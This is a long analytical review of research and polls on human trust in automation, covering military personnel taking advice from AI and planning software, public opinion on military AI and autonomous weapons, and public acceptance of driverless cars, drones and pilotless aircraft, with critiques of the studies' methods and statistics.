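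The larger problem with using the survey to study attitudes toward automation is that a Reaper has a pilot. The controller talks to that pilot by radio, much as she would to a fighter pilot. Anderson and colleagues note that a truly automated combat aircraft would probably work with her very differently. The survey therefore measured how people feel about a pilot who is far from the danger, which is weak evidence of how they would treat software that proposes a plan.

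### Service members and planning software

Five of the 48 participants in Clare's priming experiment, which involved planning software, were current or former members of the military. On the 12-statement trust checklist that everyone completed after the final mission, these five averaged 0.8 and the other 43 averaged 14.3. Scores could range from −28 to 44, and giving the middle answer to every statement would produce a score of 8. On average, then, the service members somewhat distrusted the planner and the civilians somewhat trusted it.

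With only five people in one group, the difference was marginal (*p* = 0.085). Clare also reports a correlation of −0.308 between military service and trust (*p* = 0.002), but that *p*-value is consistent with counting each person twice, once per mission. Counting each of the 48 people once would give about 0.03. The passages participants read beforehand don't obviously explain the low score among the five, since three had read praise of the planner and two had read complaints.

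Clare suggests that service members may lose trust faster when automation makes poor recommendations, because they know that a bad decision could endanger their team. They may also remember earlier failures of military automation. But because the score was taken at the end of the experiment, it does not measure prior attitude and cannot distinguish people who lost trust quickly from people who had little to begin with. Still, it is consistent with the unfavourable opinions of participants with military experience in the 2010 experiment.

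Clare cites an earlier study of tools to help ships avoid collisions. In the study's preliminary interviews, civilians seemed more receptive to automated planning than military personnel did, but after people had tested a prototype, the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

Surveys of military attitudes toward AI give a less negative picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, including a survey of US cadets. Respondents tended to trust AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. Merritt's 2019 study likewise found that welcoming automation is distinct from believing it needs no monitoring.

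Researchers have also adapted the implicit association test to two reconnaissance robots that the US Army uses, a small tracked vehicle and the dog-like Spot. They tested 113 undergraduates rather than soldiers. The students sorted words and pictures faster when they used the same key for Spot and pleasant words (877 milliseconds on average) than when they used the same key for the tracked vehicle and pleasant words (939 milliseconds), which suggests an implicit preference for Spot.

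The students' test scores had almost no correlation with their answers to two questionnaires about robots (0.05 and −0.09). This is weak evidence that implicit and stated attitudes differ, because the test compared a dog-like robot with another robot, while the questionnaires covered robots in general. A person who likes all robots could answer the questionnaires favourably and show no preference on the test.

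### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people use advice in a military task. It included about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of urban adults in Russia and China and of all adults in the other seven countries.

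Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more in which some of the features were partly or completely hidden. They had seven or ten seconds to judge each of these ten.

After most of these judgements, an adviser recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants had no adviser and could not change their answer.

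#### Knowledge of AI and acceptance of its advice

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew almost nothing about AI would be wary of it, that people with some knowledge would rely on it too much, and that those with the most knowledge would use it appropriately. They measured AI background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined factual knowledge, familiarity from news and conversation, and experience programming or using AI.

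Their statistical model fits this pattern. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the lowest scores on the background index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. The parts of the index followed similar curves, with figures of 19%, 29% and 22% for familiarity.

The fall in switching at high levels of background is less certain than the rise at lower levels. The published coefficients place the peak at an index of about 0.42, but the average participant scored 0.23 and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. So for most of the sample, more background meant more switching. The 16% figure appears to be the model's estimate for a score of 1, but according to the summary statistics, nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

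Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance because it includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn did look at accuracy among participants who had done badly during practice. Those with more AI background made better use of the AI's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps people judge when to follow AI advice.

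Many participants could hardly do the task without help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Luck could explain most of the variation in their practice scores. Even so, people who got every practice picture right later switched their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. A lucky start may have made the high scorers more confident, and so more likely to reject advice, even though they were no better at the task.

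#### Attitude toward AI

Horowitz and Kahn measured trust in AI with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". They conclude that people with favourable attitudes were more likely to accept an AI's advice. In their results table, however, the coefficient for "AI sentiment" is negative in all four models that include it, and significant at the 5% level in one. If a high score means a favourable attitude, which the table does not specify, these results contradict the conclusion.

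Attitude more clearly affected how people responded to information about the AI. Participants with above-average trust were substantially more likely to switch when the AI had been extensively tested, but testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. Briefing operators on a planner's excellent test results may therefore mostly persuade those who already trust AI.

### The same task at West Point

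In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong AI advice. They did so in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages seem to be shares of all AI recommendations in the easier rounds, including the correct ones. For wrong recommendations alone, the rates in the researchers' model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

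The cadets' apparent reluctance to take good advice is more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and describe this as algorithm aversion. They write that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the published total seems too high for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so cadets would have received about 524 AI recommendations in all, close to the published total of 516. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the figures do not show that either group was averse to algorithms.

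Attitudes toward AI do not explain the cadets' advantage. Their average trust in AI was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the civilians. Neither beliefs about AI nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice, although the cadets had much more AI background. Despite their similar average trust, the two groups held different opinions. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and beneficial, but also to worry about its dangers. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians agreed.

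The difference between the cadets and the civilians may come from military training or from the cadets' greater skill at recognising the aircraft. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by switching to an adviser that is right half the time. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect.

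The groups also differed in nationality, sex and year of testing. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Even if the cadets' training explains the difference between the groups, other soldiers may not have had that training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that it is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. It would be sensible behaviour in a real unit, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random.

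### Public support for military AI

Most citizens have no experience with automated military planners, so they have to judge them by something more familiar. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026 of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each set, the AI either advised people, acted with a person involved, or acted autonomously.

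Respondents supported non-lethal uses of military AI more than lethal ones, and their support fell as automation increased. In every country, they least supported AI that applies lethal force fully autonomously. But they did not reject military AI in general, and their views on it depended most on whether they thought AI was beneficial. People who favoured using military force were also more supportive.

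Some respondents believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. They were more likely to oppose fully autonomous lethal force, but their belief had little relation to overall support across the six uses. General opinion of AI did predict overall support. This pattern fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that attitudes best predict responses that are about as general or specific as the attitudes themselves.

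Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some respondents consider it a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for risk, benefit and support together.

#### Rivals and the protection of troops

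Americans are more likely to support autonomous weapons when they seem necessary to keep up with other countries. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that US defence officials similarly present AI as a race that the country could lose.

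Horowitz showed in 2016 that American opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the scenario. In his survey experiments, people became more supportive of developing the weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might develop them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect US troops. When a question gives no context, respondents each imagine their own scenario, so two people who give opposite answers might agree if they imagined the same one.

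The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026. Given the option, 49% favoured researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, while 21% favoured deployment. Someone in the first group could reasonably have answered either yes or no to Gallup's question about development.

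#### A question about two things at once

Some poll questions combine two issues, which makes it impossible to tell what people support. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) gives the full wording of a poll for an advocacy group that favours limits on AI. One question was whether the US military should introduce safeguards against using AI "for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". Someone who objected to only one of these uses would probably answer yes, whichever one it was.

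The preceding questions could also have influenced the answers. Respondents had just read that "some experts warn" of unprecedented government surveillance, and 76% had said this concerned them. Many were probably thinking about their own privacy when they reached the question about safeguards.

Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75% of respondents to the same poll agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. The result does not show what respondents counted as meaningful. They may have been thinking of an officer who approves each target after ten seconds or one who spends an hour on it, since both exercise some judgement.

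### Opinion after the Iran war

AI-supported targeting drew criticism soon after the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) describes a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed over 150 people, most of them young children. Much of the early news coverage was about whether an AI model had selected the school as a target.

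The polls cannot show whether this changed public support for military AI, because Gallup's poll, the nine-country survey and the ITIF poll all came before the war, and later pollsters asked different questions.

The closest comparison concerns a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that wanted to keep its tools from being used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In ITIF's poll, three days before the war, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, while 29% thought they must give the military full access. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question on 6–9 March, in the first days of the war, and found that 44% thought companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it wants.

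The ratio between the two sides was almost the same in both polls, at about 1.8 to one. This is slight evidence that the start of the war did not change opinion much. But the polls worded their questions differently, and most people had had little time to learn how the military was using AI.

The March answers also differed by party. Democrats favoured the companies' right to set restrictions by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. People who expected AI to benefit society were almost evenly divided. Many respondents may have been choosing between a company and a government rather than judging the technology.

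Few Americans seem to have heard much about the targeting even months later. In September, Mother Jones reported on a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war. The article's figures cannot all be right, because it also reports that almost two-thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all", which adds up to well over 100%. The reported result is about awareness, and people who have not heard of a practice cannot have changed their minds because of it.

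Opinion of AI in general did worsen. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, found that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. If people judge military AI by their general opinion of the technology, as Jungherr's results suggest, support for it may fall for reasons unrelated to the war. A pollster would have to repeat one of the earlier questions word for word to find out whether support has fallen.

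### From an opinion to a decision

Even an accurate survey of soldiers' attitudes might not reliably predict what they do on duty, because their superiors make many of the relevant decisions. A controller who prefers manned aircraft will use a Reaper drone if it is the only aircraft overhead. An operator who distrusts an automated planner may have orders to open each of its proposals within 30 seconds.

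Procedures can also make people rely on automation more than they would choose to. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures instructed personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, the resulting errors would come from decisions higher up, whatever the operator thought. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of US Patriot missile batteries in 2003, when failures in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. An established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings also contributed. A sceptical operator in such a unit would have had to break with that practice to act on her doubts.

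Commanders can also decide how certain a machine must be before anyone acts on its output, and an analyst's opinion of AI has little influence on a threshold that someone else has set. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to approve each strike were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

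Staffing may matter just as much. Using Maven, a US targeting system that uses AI, an Army unit of 20 people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting team of over 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people cannot do that much work by hand, so they would have to accept most of the system's output or select far fewer targets. In the earlier model's terms, each check takes so much time that trusting and distrusting operators would behave alike.

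Training could also weaken the link between attitude and behaviour by teaching people to make certain checks every time, but it does not always hold under pressure. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Their attitudes toward automation, measured beforehand in calm conditions, would probably not have predicted this decision.

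A soldier's attitude can still matter, because orders may require her to open a proposal but cannot make her read it carefully. The correlation between trust and monitoring in Patton's review suggests that her attitude is most likely to affect how closely she pays attention. An experiment could test this by giving soldiers the same planner under strict and loose procedures and recording where they look as well as what they approve.

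A citizen's attitude has a less direct effect, because supporting an autonomous weapon in a poll does not involve following a plan. But public opinion can affect what operators are free to decide. If voters persuaded a government to require human approval for every strike, a system that would otherwise act alone would have to work at level 5 of the automation scale, where an operator's opinion of the software could influence whether a strike goes ahead.

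## Public acceptance of driverless vehicles, drones and pilotless aircraft

A passenger in a self-driving taxi decides only whether to ride. Most research on public acceptance therefore measures whether people would use a driverless vehicle at all, and most respondents have never been in one.

### The technology acceptance model

Much of this research uses the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to predict whether office workers would use new software. In the model, people's intention to use a technology depends on how much they think it would help them (perceived usefulness) and how little effort they think it would take (perceived ease of use). This intention then leads to use.

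Driverless cars can injure people, so researchers have added trust and perceived risk to the model. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* describes Zhang's extension, which includes initial trust and the perceived risks to safety and privacy. *Drive Right* (2022) describes a virtual-reality simulator meant to shape public trust in driverless cars, and uses a questionnaire on trust, risk, usefulness, ease of use and intention to use them. Trust, usefulness and ease of use are expected to raise intention, while perceived risk is expected to lower it. For example, someone might find a robotaxi useful and its app easy to use, yet not intend to take one because she fears a crash.

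Meta-analyses agree that usefulness and trust affect whether people intend to use autonomous vehicles. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022), in *Early bird catches the worm!*, combined 65 studies of 37,076 people and found that the main predictors of intention were usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025), in *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, combined 107 studies and found that ease of use had only a weak effect, which is unsurprising because a passenger has almost nothing to operate. They also found that the prospect of losing personal control was a critical influence.

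There is much less evidence for the model's last step, from intention to actual use. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* (Kaye, Somoray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 articles and defined acceptance as an attitude, an intention or a willingness to use the vehicles in future. Nearly all the studies measured it by asking people.

Models that predict people's intention to use automation can look very accurate. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) describes a study of Hong Kong drivers in which a model that included trust explained 68% of the variation in intention to use automated vehicles, equivalent to a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and stated intentions. Among operators, however, trust explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they depended on automation.

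The difference comes mostly from what the researchers were predicting. The Hong Kong model predicted some questionnaire answers from others, and people tend to keep their answers consistent. Predicting whether someone will ride in a driverless car on a given day is harder, because it also depends on the price, the weather and whether a friend offers them a lift.

### Recent surveys on driverless cars

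Most Americans say they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car, though the share who are comfortable depends on the situation they are asked about. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). It found that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports similar results from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, 22% walking or cycling near one, and 16% sharing a ride with strangers.

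Questions about taxis get more favourable answers. In July 2025, 58% of men and 31% of women told Marist Poll that they would take a self-driving taxi, or about 44% overall. In a 2026 survey by the car-industry company Cox Automotive, 55% were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. These results are compatible with Pew's, because a person can be open to trying a robotaxi once and still expect to be nervous throughout the ride.

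Owning a driverless car is a larger commitment, and fewer people want to. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 19% of Americans said they would own or lease one if the cars became widely available in the next 20 years, the same share as in 2018. Over the same period, the share expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%.

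The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The figures below come from Fortune (2017), two Automotive Fleet articles, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

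| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Later in 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | Over 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving vehicles has fallen since 2023, but in 2025 it was still above its 2022 level and close to that of late 2017. If AAA interviewed about 1,000 drivers each time, the true drop over the last year could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percentage points. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it rose from 9% to 13% over the same year.

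News of accidents may explain some of the reversals. In March 2018, between two of the AAA surveys, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which news of an autonomous car accident lowered trust, especially among people who had been positive about the technology. Those people then stopped tweeting about its benefits.

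Opinion also varies between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* describes Britons as the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* presents that 73% as discomfort with allowing the cars on British roads, but its table gives the same figure for riding in one. In Singapore, 43% would be comfortable riding and 44% uncomfortable, and Poles were almost as evenly split. In the United States, 31% would be comfortable, a higher share than in Pew's survey. The two pollsters gave respondents different answer options, though, and people may not interpret "fairly comfortable" and "somewhat comfortable" the same way.

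#### How many people have ridden in one

Survey estimates of how many Americans have been in a driverless car range from 5% (Pew) to 18% (Cox), with Batur and Pendyala at 7% and Gallup at 10%. Growth over time cannot explain the whole range, because Gallup's poll came before Pew's but found a higher share. Cox's figure is especially hard to reconcile with *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), which reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed in early 2026 had recently used a robotaxi, even though robotaxis operate there.

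Some people who say they have ridden in a driverless car may be counting rides in cars that need a driver. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver support systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision. Even a small number of such mistakes can badly distort survey results when few people have ridden in a driverless car. If 5% of adults have done so and 5% of the others wrongly say they have, about 10% will report a ride, and nearly half of them will never have been in a driverless car.

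### Whether a ride changes people's minds

People who say they have ridden in a driverless car view the technology much more favourably than those who have not. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. In Pew's, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders.

But people choose whether to ride, and those who like the idea are more likely to try it. Riders also differ from other people in age and education. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education.

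Selection could explain the entire gap in comfort. If a ride never changed anyone's mind, people who are comfortable with driverless cars would have to be about eight times as likely to ride as everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's figures, combined with the 7% of adults who have ridden, imply that about 20% of comfortable people have taken a ride, compared with 2.6% of everyone else. A ratio of eight is large, but it is between the ratios for education and age, and comfort should affect the decision to ride more directly than either.

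Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in the Cox survey said their perception of autonomous vehicles had improved after riding in one. This is better evidence that riding changes attitudes than the gap between riders and non-riders, because it concerns change within the same person. However, it relies on riders' memories of their earlier views, and those who enjoyed the ride may exaggerate their earlier doubts. It also does not show how the most fearful people would react, since they are the least likely to have taken a ride.

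To test whether riding in driverless vehicles makes people more comfortable with them, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone the same questions before and after. They should compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, because people who accept may already differ from those who decline. If 60% accepted and comfort was 12 points higher afterward in the group with the offer, the average effect on those who rode because of it would be 12 / 0.6, or 20 points.

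Experience does not seem to remove the wish for control. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and riders were about as likely to want this as non-riders. Riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, so many of them evidently trust the car but still want to be able to take over.

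### Prior trust and what drivers do

Owners of partly automated cars resemble the operator of a planner more than robotaxi passengers do, because they can intervene. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, a different scale from the ten-level one used for planners. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. At Level 5, the car never needs a driver.

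In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers of these cars about their attitudes and their use of the automation. The drivers' average trust in the car to keep its speed and distance was 4.41 on a five-point scale. Surveys of owners cannot show whether an earlier attitude affected their driving. Someone who distrusted such systems would probably not have bought the car, and an owner's trust today may be the result of using it.

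Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, observed behaviour directly. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving each completed three drives of about 15 minutes in a Level 3 simulator. They could watch YouTube while the car drove and take control whenever they liked. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants believed half their pay depended on how the drive went.

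| | Sunny drive | Risky drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell by around a third after a failure, whether it came early or late in the drive. Among drivers who had the failures early, trust then recovered fully and monitoring returned to its earlier level.

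Trust, takeovers and monitoring all changed with the situation, but this does not show that trusting people watched the road less than distrustful people in the same drive. A swerve gives people a good reason to take the wheel whatever they think of automation, and the experimenters recorded trust during the drives rather than beforehand. Ebinger and colleagues also note that several earlier studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring in cars, while others found none.

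An experiment that changed people's initial trust gives stronger evidence that it matters. In *Introduction matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people introductory information designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. People in the high-trust group looked at the road less than those in the low-trust group. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they reacted more than a second later on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the low-trust group.

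Trust before a drive can therefore affect how closely people watch, which fits the link between trust and monitoring in Patton's review of operator studies. It is less clear that a long-held opinion of automation in general would have the same effect as a few minutes of praise or warnings about the particular car. None of these results shows that such an opinion predicts how often drivers switch the automation on.

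### Drones

Most people encounter drones as bystanders, so their opinions are about what others should be allowed to do with them. In *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans in five of those years and collected over 7,000 responses. They randomly varied the name they gave the technology, its purpose, how autonomous it was, whether a public or private body used it, and whether they described the purpose as achieving something good or preventing something bad.

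Between 2014 and 2019, people came to trust drones, their users and their regulators more, but overall support for the technology did not increase. In the acceptance model, more trust should lead to more acceptance if nothing else changes. Privacy, which was among the most common concerns, may be one reason it did not, since a person can object to a drone because they believe it films reliably.

The trend is uncertain because the 2014 and 2015 samples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, while the later ones were nationally representative. The researchers used both kinds of sample in 2016 and adjusted for the difference between them, but the adjustment works only if that difference was the same in other years.

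The name used for the technology accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in support, which was highest for "drone" and lowest for "unmanned aerial vehicle" and "unmanned aerial system". But the name accounted for over 20% of the variation in whether people had heard of the technology. An organisation that avoids the word "drone" because it sounds sinister is therefore more likely to confuse people than to gain their support.

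Support may have changed since 2019. The war in Ukraine has regularly put small armed drones in the news, and security was already the least popular purpose in these surveys.

### Familiarity with four technologies

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked two representative samples of 1,000 US adults, one in 2018 and one in 2020, about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. Respondents rated their support for each from 1 to 4. In 2020, average support was about 2.4 for vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, and 2.0 for weapons.

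The 2020 survey also included an index of familiarity with AI, from 0 to 5, based on whether people used AI at home or work, believed they used algorithms to choose films and music, and could answer two questions about AI methods. Moving from low to high familiarity was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence. Familiarity had no significant relationship with support for weapons.

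Use of AI, rather than knowledge of it, accounted for these results. People who answered the knowledge questions correctly were no more supportive of any of the four technologies. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard. But Kaye and colleagues' review found that people who knew more about automated vehicles had less intention of using them, so well-informed people may really be less enthusiastic.

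#### Handing over the driving

Horowitz and colleagues also expected people to accept automation more readily if they already let someone else do the task. Among people who had used a ride-sharing app before the pandemic, about 64% supported autonomous vehicles and about 54% would use one, compared with 42% and 32% of those who had not. The difference in support remained after adjusting for age, education, AI experience and other characteristics.

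However, support was about the same among people who used the apps a few times a year (63%) and a few times a week (64%). If being driven by strangers gradually made people comfortable with giving up control, frequent users should have been more supportive. A single ride may be enough, or the kind of person who installs a ride-sharing app may also like the idea of driverless cars. Willingness to use an autonomous vehicle did rise with how often people used the apps, but frequent users would also get more out of a robotaxi.

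The paper's title says that familiarity breeds both trust and contempt, but the evidence for contempt is weaker. People without a driving licence, who cannot be attached to doing their own driving, supported autonomous vehicles slightly more than licensed drivers did, but the difference was not significant. Autonomous surgery was also no more popular than autonomous driving, even though patients always leave surgery to someone else.

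People were generally less willing to use a technology than to support it. For vehicles in 2020, average support was 2.41 and willingness to ride was 2.19. For weapons, willingness to use was higher than support, but the question about use concerned a military mission of high importance to national security. Such a mission exposes the respondent to no new risk, and its importance gives them a reason to agree.

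#### Flying without a pilot

Airline passengers seem reluctant to accept pilotless aircraft, even though they already leave the flying to someone else and cannot see what the pilots are doing. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, and 17% said they were likely to. The result resembles the one for surgery, which suggests that trusting a trained professional does not make people ready to trust a machine in the professional's place.

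Survey answers about flights with one pilot instead of two would be harder to interpret, because a passenger who refuses such a flight might doubt the automation or might worry that the pilot will fall ill or become overworked. A pollster could separate these objections by describing the same aircraft twice, once with automation that can land it unaided if the pilot collapses and once with a second pilot on the ground who can land it.

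### From the operator's screen to the passenger's seat

People revise their opinions of a system as they use it, and passengers probably do too, but their experience is less informative. An operator soon notices if a planner is wrong one time in five. Suppose one robotaxi has a serious crash every 10,000 rides and another has one every 1,000. A passenger who takes 100 rides has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious crash in the first and a 90% chance in the second. She will learn whether the car brakes smoothly and finds her address, but she most likely won't be able to tell which car is ten times as dangerous.

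Someone who neither rides in robotaxis nor sees them on the street has to depend on reports, which are not a fair sample of trips. If robotaxis make a million trips with 100 accidents, and the news covers half of the accidents but only ten of the uneventful trips, then 50 of the 60 trips a reader hears about ended in an accident. If she moves her trust toward the performance she observes, as in the updating rule for operators, her trust will fall even though 99.99% of trips went well. A city resident who sees the cars stop for pedestrians every day has better evidence, even if she never rides in one.

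The principle that specific attitudes predict specific acts carries over more directly. A company that wants to know how many people will take a robotaxi to the airport next month should ask about that trip, at a stated price, rather than about comfort with driverless cars. The answers would still be only intentions, which the company would need to compare with bookings.

The greatest difference between operators and robotaxi passengers is control. Even slight control can make people more willing to accept an algorithm, and passengers have none over the driving, so results from operators may overestimate how readily people will accept driverless vehicles. A steering wheel would give passengers the control they want, but someone who had been reading email might grab it at the wrong moment.

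### Campaigns to raise trust

The case for raising public trust is strongest if driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, because people who avoid them out of mistaken fear then travel at greater risk. Fear can also keep people from the experience that might reduce it. James suggests that wider adoption may depend more on public exposure and trust than on technological advances alone. *Drive Right* asked participants about using its simulator, a cheap way to provide exposure, at car dealerships and driving schools. But a simulated car performs as well as its programmers choose, so the trust people gain from it may not match how well a real car performs.

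The main objection is that people's trust in a car should depend on how well it drives. A campaign that raises trust regardless of a car's quality will make people more willing to ride in bad cars as well as good ones. It could also affect drivers who are supposed to be watching the road, because many Americans already think that driver support systems don't need supervision, and the campaign would reach them too. That misunderstanding could lead to crashes, as the collisions in Körber's experiment show.

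Better information may not produce trust. Pavlov, in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports that the share of Americans who could correctly define full vehicle automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while an index of confidence in the technology did not change.

Some people oppose driverless cars because of worries that a low crash rate would not relieve, such as losing their jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of survey answers from 4,631 Americans. About 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap. People who knew more about the vehicles were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect these harms. Behram Wali, who led the study, argues that raising awareness is useful but cannot address worries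 about employment. He proposes retraining and stronger social safety nets for those worries.

Many people who are worried about safety want evidence. In the Cox survey, 64% of those who had never taken a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. An advocacy group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, polled residents of Austin, Dallas and Houston. Between 22% and 36% thought autonomous vehicles were safe, and at least 80% in each city wanted companies to report every collision to the government, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. The group may have chosen questions to suit its campaign, but requiring companies to report collisions would help people whatever the reports showed.

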